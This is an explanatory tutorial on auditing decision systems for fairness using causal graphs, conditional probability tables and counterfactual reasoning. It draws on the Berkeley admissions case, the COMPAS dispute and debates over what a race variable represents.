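# Auditing Decision Systems for Fairness with Causal Graphs and Conditional Probability Tables

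## What a causal fairness audit asks and the concepts it uses

In a causal fairness audit, an auditor examines how a decision system treats different groups of people, using an explicit model of how those people's characteristics affect one another. A decision system here means any program, statistical model or language model that makes decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. The auditor picks a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as race, gender or age for which the law or the auditor's own standard restricts unequal treatment. The auditor then asks whether the system's decisions depend on that attribute and, if so, by what route.

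The route matters because the same difference between two groups can arise in fair or unfair ways. The usual example predates machine learning and involves no computer program.

### The Berkeley admissions of 1973

For autumn 1973, the Graduate Division of the University of California, Berkeley, decided on 12,763 applications, 8,442 from men and 4,321 from women. It admitted about 44 per cent of the men and 35 per cent of the women. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell calculated that this was 277 fewer women than equal rates would have produced, a shortfall far too large to attribute to chance. When they looked for the departments responsible, they found that only four of the 85 with usable figures had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, a combined shortfall of 26 women. Six had admitted significantly fewer men than expected, a combined shortfall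 of 64 men.

The explanation was that men and women had applied to different departments. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English and 2 per cent of those to mechanical engineering, and the departments that attracted women tended to be hard to get into. When Bickel and his co-authors recalculated the expected numbers department by department, they found that Berkeley had admitted 60 more women than expected. The reversal is clearest in the six largest departments, which together admitted 44.5 per cent of men and 30.4 per cent of women, according to R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*. But when Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, averaged the departmental rates with the same weights for both sexes, they got 39 per cent for men and 43 per cent for women.

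Bickel and his co-authors concluded that the admissions committees had on the whole been fair, and that the disparity arose earlier, from the schooling and socialisation that steered women towards crowded fields. The admissions figures alone cannot establish this. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) recounts the statistician William Kruskal's objection that comparing men and women within departments is misleading if something unrecorded affects both where people apply and whether they get in. For example, if the few women who applied to engineering in 1973 were unusually strong candidates, equal admission rates would suggest that the department was biased against women.

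More data on candidates would not settle every question about fairness. Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, point out that a college might reasonably disclaim responsibility for women's choice of department, but could hardly do so if it had lowered admission rates in the departments women chose. The verdict therefore depends on how gender, department choice and admission are related, and on which of those relations the auditor is willing to accept.

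### Statistical criteria

Most fairness criteria leave such relations out. Write A for the protected attribute, Ŷ for the decision (1 for approval), Y for the outcome that the decision tries to anticipate, such as repayment of a loan, and R for the system's score if it produces one. The gap is the approval rate of group 1 minus the approval rate of group 0; at Berkeley, with men as group 1, it was 9.7 percentage points. Four criteria are in common use:

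- *Demographic parity* requires a gap of zero: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).
- *The four-fifths ratio*, which comes from the legal literature, requires the lower approval rate to be at least 0.8 times the higher one. Berkeley's ratio was 0.78.
- *Equal error rates*, also known as equalized odds, require P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) for y = 0 and for y = 1. People who would repay then have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so do people who would not.
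- *Calibration* requires P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 1) for every score r, so that a given score carries the same risk in both groups.

Equal error rates and calibration can conflict. COMPAS is a risk score that courts in Broward County, Florida, used before trial. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9 per cent of black defendants as medium or high risk, against 23.5 per cent of white ones. The company behind COMPAS replied that the score was calibrated, and later analyses supported this. Both sides had calculated correctly. In the data, 52 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, and when base rates differ like this, no imperfect score can have both equal error rates and calibration. Chiappa and Isaac think the dispute missed a more basic problem, which is that both criteria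 treat the recorded outcome as a legitimate standard. If police concentrate on neighbourhoods where many residents are not white, race already influences the record of reoffending, yet a score that predicted that record perfectly would satisfy both criteria.

All four criteria depend only on the joint distribution of group, score, decision and outcome, or the probability of every combination of their values. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) constructed two situations a lender might face. In one, group membership is correlated with repayment, and the most accurate score adds a correction for the applicant's group. In the other, group membership is correlated with wealth, the chance of repayment depends on wealth alone, and the most accurate score is wealth. They chose the numbers so that group, score and repayment have exactly the same joint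 distribution in both. So no criterion of this kind can pass one lender and fail the other, although the first profiles people by group and the second does not. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) proved that no such criterion can in general determine whether the protected attribute affects an optimal prediction by a route the auditor has not accepted.

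### Causal graphs and conditional probability tables

The auditor needs a causal graph to describe routes. The graph connects variables with arrows that run from cause to effect and never form a cycle. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of the variable's values for every combination of values of its direct causes. The graph and tables together form a causal Bayesian network.

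Bickel and his co-authors invented a university small enough to write out in full. Its department of machismatics receives applications from 400 men and 200 women and admits half of each. Its department of social warfare receives applications from 150 men and 450 women and admits a third of each. The natural graph is gender → department → admission, with these tables:

| Variable | Direct cause | Probabilities |
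|---|---|---|
| Gender | none | man 0.458, woman 0.542 |
| Department | gender | machismatics: 0.727 for men, 0.308 for women |
| Admission | department | 0.5 in machismatics, 0.333 in social warfare |

Multiplying the tables gives the joint distribution:

P(gender, department, admission) = P(gender) × P(department | gender) × P(admission | department)

The same rule holds for any number of variables, with one factor for each variable, conditional on its direct causes. The probability that a random applicant is a man who applies to machismatics and is admitted is 0.458 × 0.727 × 0.5, or 0.167, which is 200 of the 1,200 applicants. Summing over departments gives an admission rate of 45.5 per cent for men and 38.5 per cent for women, a gap of seven points even though both departments treat the sexes identically.

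An auditor of a decision system doesn't have to guess the decision's conditional probability table, because they can run the system to see how it responds to any input. The auditor assumes everything upstream of the decision, and this assumed joint distribution of applicants is called the population model.

### Conditioning and intervening

A conditional probability describes the people who happen to have some characteristic, but it does not generally give the effect of changing that characteristic. In Chiappa and Isaac's example of exercise and heart health, age is a confounder because young people exercise more and have healthier hearts regardless of exercise.

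In an invented example, half the population is young, and 80 per cent of the young exercise, compared with 20 per cent of the old. Exercise raises the chance of a healthy heart from 80 to 90 per cent among the young and from 50 to 60 per cent among the old. Overall, 84 per cent of people who exercise have healthy hearts, compared with 56 per cent of those who do not. Exercise accounts for only 10 points of this 28-point difference. The other 18 arise because people who exercise are more likely to be young, and the young are more likely to have healthy hearts whether or not they exercise.

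An intervention sets a variable to a value by replacing its own mechanism and leaving every other mechanism unchanged. Making everyone exercise deletes the arrow from age to exercise; the age distribution stays as it was, and so does the table for heart health. The notation is do(a), for setting A to the value a. If everyone exercised, 75 per cent would have healthy hearts (half of 90 plus half of 60), and if nobody did, 65 per cent would. That recovers the ten points. The calculation is an instance of the back-door formula:

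P(y | do(a)) = Σ_c P(y | a, c) P(c)

Ordinary conditioning has the same form, but it weights by P(c | a), the age distribution of people who actually exercise, instead of P(c), the age distribution of everyone.

The formula is valid only if the set of variables C contains no effects of A and blocks every back-door path, meaning every path between A and Y that begins with an arrow pointing into A. If no set of recorded variables meets these conditions because a common cause is unrecorded, the effect may not be identified, meaning that the graph and the data do not determine it.

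Controlling for more variables is therefore not always safer. Department choice at Berkeley is a mediator, meaning that gender affects it and it affects admission. Comparing men and women within a department removes the part of gender's influence that runs through department choice, as Bickel and his co-authors intended. But if Kruskal's hidden factor exists, it also affects department choice. Gender and the hidden factor then become correlated among applicants to the same department, even if they are unrelated among all applicants, and the comparison mixes the hidden factor's effect with any direct effect of gender.

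### Structural causal models and three levels of question

An auditor needs a structural causal model to determine what would have happened to a particular person under different circumstances, because a conditional probability table gives only frequencies. In a structural causal model, each variable is an exact function of its direct causes and an unobserved noise term, which represents everything about the person that the model leaves out.

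Suppose the machismatics department decides by tossing a coin for each applicant. One version of this policy admits everyone whose coin lands heads, and another admits men on heads and women on tails. Both versions admit half the men and half the women, and would still do so under any intervention on gender or department. But gender makes no difference to anyone's result in the first version, while in the second, every applicant to machismatics would have had the opposite result if they had been of the other sex and applied to the same department.

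Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind much of this theory, sorts causal questions into levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). Applied to admissions they look like this:

| Level | Typical question | What an answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How much lower is the admission rate for women? | The joint distribution |
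| Intervention | How would a department's admission rate change if every application to it came from a man? | A causal graph with its tables |
| Counterfactual | Would this rejected woman have got in had she been a man? | A structural causal model, or assumptions about one |

The third column follows Pearl's note *3 layer causal hierarchy*, according to which causal Bayesian networks can answer interventional questions, while counterfactual questions need structural equations or known properties of those equations. More data of the same kind will not let an auditor answer questions at the next level. Bhadane and colleagues define fairness at each level for a simple Berkeley model without hidden common causes, and prove that a process that is fair at the counterfactual level is also fair at the other two, though the reverse does not always hold. They also prove that the definitions are compatible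 with exactly the same set of observational distributions, so admissions records that fit one definition fit them all.

### When the direction of the arrows matters

The gap is a measure of association, so in a modelled population it depends only on the joint distribution and is the same for every graph that yields that distribution.

The invented university shows this too. Its graph can start from department instead of gender, with arrows from department to gender and from department to admission. Each department receives half the applications, and men send two-thirds of those to machismatics and a quarter of those to social warfare. Multiplying the tables for this graph gives the same joint distribution as before, and so the same seven-point gap.

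The two graphs explain the gap differently. In the first, setting every applicant's gender to man instead of woman raises the admission rate from 38.5 to 45.5 per cent. In the second, the rate stays at 41.7 per cent because no arrow leaves gender. The second graph is implausible because choosing machismatics does not turn an applicant into a man, but we know this from knowledge of the world, not from the figures. The right direction for an arrow between income and neighbourhood, for example, is much less obvious.

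An auditor who only wants to measure the size of a gap can use whichever graph is easiest to fill in, and should focus on getting the probabilities right. To attribute the gap to a cause, the auditor must also justify the graph's arrows. In both cases, the result describes the modelled population and applies to real applicants only as far as the model resembles them.

### The steps of an audit

The order of work follows from these dependencies:

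1. Decide what the protected attribute stands for, since "gender" could mean a box on a form or a lifetime of different treatment.
2. Draw the causal graph.
3. Fill the conditional probability tables from data or, where data run out, from judgement.
4. Generate applicants from the population model, run the decision system on them and measure the gap.
5. Split the gap into path-specific effects, the parts that travel along chosen causal paths.
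6. Test individual cases for counterfactual fairness, the requirement that a person's decision would be distributed the same had their protected attribute been different.
7. If the system is a language model, adapt the tests to applicants who reach it as text.
8. Repeat the work with other defensible graphs and tables, to find out whether the verdict survives.

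## Deciding what the race or gender variable stands for

An auditor who puts "race" in a causal graph and changes its value has to say what the variable stands for. It could stand for an entry in a database, the impression a recruiter forms, a single feature such as a name or a dialect, or a person's whole social position. Whether a system passes the audit can depend on this choice.

Suppose a firm uses a program to choose which job applicants to interview. Half the applicants are white and half are Black, and all have the same qualifications. The firm keeps their race in a personnel database that the program never reads. The program sees only names and neighbourhoods. Every white applicant has a white-sounding name and every Black applicant a Black-sounding one. In the white group, 80 per cent live in a wealthy district called the Heights, compared with 30 per cent of the Black group, and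 everyone else lives in the Flats. The program's interview rates are:

| Neighbourhood | White-sounding name | Black-sounding name |
|---|---|---|
| Heights | 60% | 55% |
| Flats | 30% | 25% |

The program therefore interviews 54 per cent of white applicants (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30) and 34 per cent of Black applicants (0.3 × 55 + 0.7 × 25). An auditor who "changes race" could report any of these figures:

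| What the auditor changes | Difference in interview rate |
|---|---|
| The race entry in the database | 0 points |
| The name alone | 5 points |
| The neighbourhood alone | 30 points |
| The name, together with each group's own mix of neighbourhoods | 20 points |

The verdict under the four-fifths ratio changes too. If the auditor swaps only the names and keeps neighbourhoods fixed, the program selects 46.5 per cent of applicants for interview when they have white-sounding names and 41.5 per cent when they have Black-sounding ones. The ratio is 0.89, so the program passes. If the auditor compares the two groups using the neighbourhoods they actually live in, the ratio is 0.63, and the program fails.

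The easiest test is to change the race or gender entry in the database, but this shows only whether the program uses the recorded label, so any firm can pass by deleting that column.

### Can race be a cause?

Editing the race on a record is much easier than changing a person's race, and some statisticians deny that changing a person's race makes sense as an idea. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) traces their slogan, "no causation without manipulation", to Paul Holland and Donald Rubin. On this view, a causal effect compares what would happen to the same unit under two treatments. Kohler-Hausmann's *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019) quotes Holland's argument that attributes can't be causes because a unit whose attribute changed would "no longer be the same unit". For Holland, a statement that race caused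 an outcome can only describe an association.

This objection affects the arrows further upstream, such as one from race to neighbourhood, but not tests of a program's inputs, since an auditor can put any name on any application.

Judea Pearl answers that an intervention is an operation on a model, and nobody has to be able to carry it out in practice. His example, which *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) repeats, is the effect of the moon's gravity on the tides. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) add the example of smoking. Researchers cannot make people smoke, but they can still estimate the effects of smoking by comparing relevantly similar people. These replies seem right about feasibility. But there is no agreed account of what it would mean for an applicant to have been of another race, whereas we know from physics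 what it would mean for the moon's pull to be weaker.

VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) avoid the problem by framing causal questions around more manipulable factors, such as education and socioeconomic status, according to *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*. They read the race coefficient in a regression as the disparity that would remain if those factors were equal. At the invented firm, if Black applicants lived in the Heights as often as white applicants do, the program would interview 49 per cent of them (0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 25). The gap would shrink from 20 points to five. The other 15 points may also be racial, because segregation may be why fewer Black applicants live in the Heights.

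*Causal Agnosticism about Race* recommends withholding judgement on whether race is a cause, since race often violates the conditions that causal inference requires. An agnostic auditor could still report the 20-point gap and the five-point effect of names, but could not say that race caused the other 15 points.

### Perceived race

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, focus on the race that a decision-maker perceives rather than a person's actual race. A perception occurs at a particular time, and an experimenter can vary it, at least in principle. Greiner, in *Timing Is Everything*, suggests treating the cause as applied when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. The auditor can then hold constant anything that came earlier, including schooling and address, without removing part of the effect. If the cause were race from birth, almost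 everything on a CV could be one of its effects, and holding those things constant would bias the estimate.

The approach works only with an identifiable decision-maker. According to the blog post *Causation and Manipulation, V*, it can be applied to a capital sentencing jury or a firm facing a discrimination suit, but not to "the public" or all employers in the United States, because in those cases there is no clear moment when the perception begins.

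At the invented firm, this reading gives the five-point effect of names. That is a reasonable answer to whether the program treats applicants worse for seeming Black, but the effect leaves out the disadvantage that applicants already have and that the program passes on through neighbourhood.

It is also hard to change perceived race without changing other perceptions. In the best-known experiment of this type, described by Mossé and colleagues, researchers randomly assigned white- or Black-sounding names to CVs and sent them to employers. The CVs with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks. But *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) cites studies in which Black-sounding names also prompted beliefs about social class and criminal records. Some employers may have responded to those beliefs.

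Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, shows that such an experiment measures an effect of perceived race only for readers whose perception of race the name changes in the intended direction. If a reader also infers a poorer neighbourhood from the name, the measured effect includes the response to neighbourhood. Leavitt doesn't consider the experiment a failure, because changing those beliefs together may be part of what makes a name racial. But the auditor no longer chooses which other beliefs stay constant. Auditors who test language models with paired names face the same difficulty, and they have no obvious way to check what a model has inferred from a name.

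### Components and proxies

*Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) treats race as a collection of elements that researchers can separate. *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox* (Wasow, 2015) gives skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status as examples. Researchers can expose a decision-maker to one racial cue or compare members of the same group who differ in one element.

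This kind of audit is useful to the firm because each result identifies something it could fix. The program responds six times as strongly to neighbourhood as to names, so removing names from applications would leave most of the gap in place. However, the auditor can't tell from the results which elements belong to race. White applicants who live in the Flats also receive the 30-point penalty for living there. And if the program penalised Black-sounding names only in the Flats, the effect of a name would depend on which neighbourhood the auditor tested it in.

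Kilbertus and colleagues turn the idea into a formal test. A proxy, in their sense, is a variable that the protected attribute affects and that the auditor thinks should not influence the decision. A system is free of proxy discrimination based on a proxy P if

P(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = P(Ŷ | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′.

The auditor intervenes on the name or address, so the test doesn't require imagining a person of another race. The firm's program fails whether the auditor uses name or neighbourhood as the proxy for race. If the auditor considers neighbourhood a legitimate criterion, only the failure on names counts.

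Deleting a proxy P from a program's inputs may not remove its influence. Suppose the firm adds a test score X = βP + N, where N stands for every influence on the score other than P, and the program ranks applicants by λ_P·P + λ_X·X. Setting P to p contributes (λ_P + λ_X·β)p to the ranking. Deleting P makes λ_P zero, but P still contributes through the test score. To cancel the influence completely, the program must use P with the weight λ_P = −λ_X·β. If living in the Heights adds ten points to an applicant's test score, the program has to subtract those ten points, which requires where the applicant lives as an input.

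The test compares results averaged over all applicants, so a program that penalised Black-sounding names in one neighbourhood and rewarded them in another could pass if the two effects cancelled out.

### Race as a social position

Kohler-Hausmann thinks the argument about manipulation misses the point. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up to see how New York treats a white man. The make-up changes the signs of race, and experiments with names do much the same. She objects that a model which treats race as an isolated change to otherwise identical people reduces race to those signs. She holds that slavery, colonisation, segregation and immigration law created the racial categories, and that skin colour and names get their racial meaning from that history. On this view, detecting discrimination requires an account of what makes up the category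 and a moral theory of fair treatment given that account, neither of which a measured effect can supply.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this objection to causal graphs. Their argument begins with modularity, the assumption that an intervention leaves all other mechanisms unchanged. Their example is a graph with an arrow from "Catholic" to "believes in papal infallibility". By modularity, one could delete the arrow, or have all Catholics attend a Saturday service at a temple, and the category "Catholic" would keep its meaning and all its other effects. That seems wrong, because the beliefs and practices are part of what constitutes Catholicism. They are not effects of it, just as the two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom that constitute a water molecule are not effects of the molecule.

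Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about Berkeley. An arrow from sex to department choice implies that sex is a trait that exists independently and then steers women away from mathematics. They argue instead that the social expectation that mathematics is for men is part of what sex means as a social status. If they are right, an auditor cannot validly split the admissions gap into a direct effect and an effect through department.

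Mossé and colleagues reply that race and the features that constitute it belong in separate models, at different levels of detail. They use the example of a bird trained to peck at red things. One model describes its behaviour in terms of red and blue, another in terms of crimson, scarlet, cyan and turquoise. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without changing its shade, but redness still causes the pecking. The two models are causally consistent if an intervention on shade has the same result as the corresponding intervention on colour. Race can be a cause in the same way, with features such as name, ancestry and neighbourhood corresponding to the shades.

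This answers the claim that no causal model can represent a socially constructed category. It also gives the auditor a condition to check, which the firm's program does not meet. Changing a white applicant from the Heights into a Black applicant from the Heights lowers the score by five points, while changing the same person into a Black applicant from the Flats lowers it by 35. Changing a white applicant from the Flats into a Black applicant from the Heights raises it by 25. All three are changes from white to Black, so "the effect of race" has no single value until the auditor specifies which underlying changes count. Mossé and colleagues accept that specifying them requires a normative judgement.

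Leavitt disputes a premise that he finds on both sides, which is that a causal effect of race must hold everything else equal. People assign racial membership by actual or presumed descent, he argues, so it can stay fixed while other attributes vary. A Black applicant from the Heights may be unusual but is still Black. This allows a whole family of effects. Write y(z, v) for the average response to an application with racial signal z and other features v. The two extremes are:

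All-else-equal effect = Σ_v [y(1, v) − y(0, v)] ρ(v)

Within-race effect = Σ_v y(1, v) q₁(v) − Σ_v y(0, v) q₀(v)

The all-else-equal effect uses the same distribution of features, ρ, for both groups, while the within-race effect uses each group's own distribution, q₁ or q₀. With white applicants as group 1, the firm's program has an all-else-equal effect of 5 points and a within-race effect of 20 points.

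The difference also matters in real data. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning and asked whether Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates. He could not distinguish the all-else-equal effect from zero, but the within-race effect was positive.

The within-race effect at the firm equals the ordinary gap. It is causal in the limited sense that the program would respond differently if it received one group's applications instead of the other's. It does not show that race caused anyone to live in the Flats, so it cannot replace the upstream part of a causal graph.

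### Choosing what to hold equal

The same record can mean different things to a decision-maker depending on the person's race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine a prosecutor who reads that police arrested both a Black and a white suspect in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The white suspect seems out of place there, while the Black suspect seems typical. Prior arrests raise a similar problem if police stop Black people more often. Suppose that, among suspects with the same number of prior arrests, prosecutors charge white suspects more often than Black suspects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that whether this is discrimination depends on whether prosecutors may take unequal policing into account when they read an arrest record.

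Leavitt agrees that the choice is substantive, and describes mixed effects, which auditors can estimate when they want to hold only some features equal. In his health care example, the US Institute of Medicine defined racial disparities in 2002 to exclude differences due to clinical need or patients' preferences. Researchers who followed that definition held health status equal across groups and let socioeconomic status differ. An auditor of hiring could likewise hold qualifications equal and let neighbourhood differ, reasoning that an employer may select for skill but not for address.

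Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, doubt that fairness audits can rely on counterfactuals about race. They consider the statement that Nora would have been admitted had she not been Latina. Its truth depends on which alternative Nora we compare her with, and they find no neutral standard for deciding which alternative is most similar to the real Nora. They also argue that the only theory of race that fits such counterfactuals is a biological one, which they reject.

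That second argument looks too strong, because Mossé and colleagues and Leavitt later defined counterfactual changes in race without assuming that race is biological. Kasirzadeh and Smart also describe counterfactual fairness as keeping everything else about the person the same, but the usual definition lets anything the attribute affects change too. Their point about similarity still holds, because someone has to decide what the attribute affects. They recommend that designers state what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it, why they regard the alternative person as similar enough, and what they lose by turning a social category into a variable.

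### Counterfactuals that leave race alone

An auditor can also avoid changing the attribute. Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, use backtracking counterfactuals, which keep every mechanism in the model as it is and change the starting conditions. The auditor asks what would have had to be different in an applicant's circumstances for the applicant to get the job, given the group the applicant actually belongs to. This method doesn't need to assume modularity because it involves no intervention.

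In the hiring example, an employer makes an offer to anyone who belongs to the majority group or whose qualifications exceed a threshold. Qualifications follow a standard normal distribution in both groups, and the threshold is zero. The auditor keeps each person's group fixed, redraws their qualifications, and looks at the cases that end in an offer. In these cases, majority applicants have the full range of qualifications, with an average of zero, while minority applicants all have above-average qualifications, with an average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean.

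Bynum and colleagues call the features a person could change, and that matter for the decision, an opportunity set S. They use asterisks for counterfactual values. Two groups g and g′ have equal counterfactual opportunity if, for every outcome y*,

P(S* | Ŷ* = y*, G = g) = P(S* | Ŷ* = y*, G = g′).

The employer's rule violates this. A related measure is the effort an applicant would need to move from their actual circumstances to ones that lead to an offer. A minority applicant one standard deviation below the threshold has to make up the full standard deviation, while a majority applicant with the same qualifications already gets an offer.

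These measures show that the rule requires more of one group, but not whether group membership caused any particular rejection. The auditor also has to decide what people can change and how likely each change is. Bynum and colleagues note that a measure of qualifications may partly reflect access to resources. Neighbourhood would raise the same problem at the invented firm. An auditor who lists it as changeable counts a move to the Heights as an opportunity for everyone in the Flats, including people who could not afford the rent.

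## Drawing the causal graph

Once the auditor has settled what the protected attribute stands for, drawing the graph takes four steps:

1. List the variables. The list should include everything the decision system reads, and also anything that might affect two or more of those variables, even if the system never reads it.
2. Give each variable a role: protected attribute, confounder, mediator or outcome. When the audit concerns a decision system, the outcome is usually the decision itself.
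3. Go through the variables pair by pair, and write down a reason for every arrow and for every missing arrow.
4. Where two variables may share a cause that nobody has recorded, join them with a dashed double-headed arrow.

The missing arrows need the most care. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, point out that an arrow only allows for an effect, which may turn out to be zero, whereas a missing arrow rules the effect out. An auditor who is unsure should therefore draw the arrow. Some missing arrows are easy to defend. The hiring program in the previous section never reads the race entry in the personnel database, so no arrow runs from that entry to the decision. Leaving out the arrow from race to neighbourhood would be much harder to defend, because it would mean assuming that race has no influence on where people live.

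Dashed arrows belong in the graph because each one can make an effect impossible to identify, and an auditor who left them out would report a number that the data do not support.

### The standard fairness model

A graph with seven variables has 21 pairs to justify, and a real application form may have dozens of variables. Plečko and Bareinboim's standard fairness model reduces the work by asking only for roles. It has four groups:

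- X, the protected attribute
- Z, the confounders, which X does not affect
- W, the mediators, which X may affect
- Y, the outcome

Arrows run from X to W and Y, from Z to W and Y, and from W to Y. A dashed arrow joins X and Z, because the attribute and the confounders may share causes. Within Z and within W, the variables can affect one another in any way.

For the COMPAS data, Plečko and Bareinboim take race as X, gender and age as Z, and the defendant's juvenile offences, prior offences and degree of charge as W. Y is reoffending within two years. The auditor decides the roles of five variables instead of the relationships between 21 pairs of variables, and then checks for hidden common causes between the groups.

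For many purposes, this simplification does not change the results. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that two graphs that sort the variables into the same groups give the same direct, indirect and spurious effects, however the arrows run inside Z and W. An auditor who wants only those three effects does not need to know whether juvenile offences affect the degree of a later charge.

The model makes the strong assumption that no two groups of variables share an unrecorded cause, except X and Z. Plečko and Bareinboim acknowledge this limitation in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) and suggest calculating bounds on the effects when the assumption is doubtful.

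In an invented example, 70 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women applying for a job have relevant experience. The employer hires 80 per cent of applicants with experience and 20 per cent of those without, so it hires 62 per cent of the men and 38 per cent of the women. If the employer rewards experience, the whole 24-point gap is an indirect effect.

But perhaps the employer ignores experience and hires on professional connections, which nobody has recorded. Men and women are equally well connected, but the best-connected 70 per cent of men and the best-connected 30 per cent of women get experience. The employer hires 80 per cent of these two groups and 20 per cent of everyone else. The records would look the same as before, but the whole gap would be a direct effect, because the employer demands better connections from women.

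Bhadane and colleagues reanalysed the Berkeley admissions with a hidden cause of this kind affecting both department choice and admission. If gender had no direct effect on admission, the records would still have to satisfy certain inequalities, so a violation would have been evidence of direct discrimination. The records satisfy the inequalities, and Bhadane and colleagues conclude that whether the admissions were fair cannot be determined from the available data.

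Auditors of a program have an advantage over auditors of an admissions committee because only the program's inputs can affect its decisions. If the auditor has all the inputs, a hidden factor can influence the decision only through those inputs. The attribute and the mediators may still have hidden common causes.

The standard fairness model also cannot separate variables in the same group. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a judge who rules that a risk score may use age, prior offences and degree of charge, but not gender or juvenile offences. The ruling allows some confounders and mediators but not others, so one number for each group is not enough. To separate the mediators, the auditor needs to know their causal order, which the model lets the auditor leave out.

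### Roles depend on the question

The same variable can have different roles in different causal graphs. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) includes example graphs for insurance and lending. In the insurance graph, age is the protected attribute. It affects driving experience, which affects accident history, which in turn affects the premium. In the lending graph, ethnicity is the protected attribute and age is a confounder, because ethnic groups can differ in average age even though ethnicity doesn't determine a person's age.

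Income is a mediator in the lending case, as it usually is in audits for race or gender, because race and gender can affect what people earn. In an audit for socioeconomic background, family income might be the protected attribute itself.

Even when education's place in the graph is clear, people may disagree about its moral status. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) notes that one account may treat a variable such as education as a legitimate mediator, while another may treat it as a proxy for accumulated disadvantage. Both accounts can use the same arrows, from race to education and from education to the decision. Better data could help estimate the strength of these arrows, but not settle whether an employer may rely on them. The paper recommends keeping such disagreements separate from uncertainty about hidden causes or the direction of an arrow, and recording all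 three on what it calls Causal Cards.

Mistakes about roles can reverse a verdict. In *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026), two analyses of the same US census data ask why more women than men have low incomes:

| Confounders | Mediators | Gap | Main component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Weekly hours | About 19 points | Direct effect, about 16 points |
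| Relationship, native country | Weekly hours, occupation | About 17 points | Spurious effect, 97% of the gap |

Berarducci and colleagues conclude from the second analysis that there is no substantial discrimination. This conclusion depends on the role they assign to "relationship", which records a person's position in their household. Its values include "husband" and "wife", so gender partly determines it by definition, and it cannot be a confounder. If it were treated as a mediator, almost the whole gap would probably count as a causal effect. Education is also a questionable confounder, because gender can affect schooling. The two analyses differ in the variables they use as well as the roles they assign, so the roles may not explain the entire change in the result.

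Even standard examples of confounders need checking for each audit. Plečko and Bareinboim give postcode as a typical confounder. That may be right in an audit for gender, but in an audit for race, where a person lives may be a result of segregation, so postcode may not be a confounder.

### The recorded outcome in COMPAS

The COMPAS dispute shows what can go wrong when an auditor chooses a fairness test without drawing the graph. Chiappa and Isaac report these rates for Broward County:

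| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, according to the record | 52% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high risk | 58% | 33% |
| Scored medium or high risk, among those who did not reoffend (false positives) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Scored low risk, among those who did reoffend (false negatives) | 28.0% | 47.7% |

Both kinds of error favoured white defendants. Those who did not reoffend were less likely to get a high score, and those who reoffended were more likely to get a low one.

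Chiappa and Isaac choose a statistical test according to which paths from race to the outcome are fair. If every path is unfair, the right test is demographic parity. If every path is fair, the score may differ between groups as much as the outcome does, and equal error rates or calibration are reasonable tests. If even one path is unfair, those two tests are wrong, because a score can pass them by reproducing the unfair path's effect.

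In the causal graph for COMPAS, race affects the recorded outcome by two routes. One runs through neighbourhood, because heavier patrols in largely non-white areas make an arrest more likely for the same conduct. The data do not include neighbourhood. The other route runs through prior arrests, which reflect the same policing and are an input to COMPAS.

To see why the tests fail, suppose that 40 per cent of Black defendants and 40 per cent of white defendants commit another offence. Police catch 80 per cent of the Black reoffenders, who live in heavily patrolled areas, and 50 per cent of the white ones, who live elsewhere. The recorded reoffending rates are then 32 per cent for Black defendants and 20 per cent for white defendants. A score that predicted this record perfectly would pass both tests, but it would miss 20 per cent of the Black defendants who actually reoffended and half of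 the white ones.

Chiappa and Isaac conclude that the conflict between equal error rates and calibration is irrelevant here. Their conclusion follows if the policing path exists, and the evidence for that path comes from research on policing. The Broward County records cannot show how much of the 13-point difference in recorded reoffending is due to policing and how much to conduct.

### Experts and algorithms

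Causal graphs can come from experts in the field, from algorithms that search for a structure in data, or from both. *Combining Fairness and Causal Graphs to Advance Both* (Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt, 2024) observes that experts often know the order in which things happen but rarely know every relationship. Algorithms can find relationships that experts miss, but they need large samples and rely on assumptions that real data often violate.

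Algorithms can also fail to determine the direction of an arrow. No algorithm could choose between the two graphs for the invented university from admissions records, but a person can immediately.

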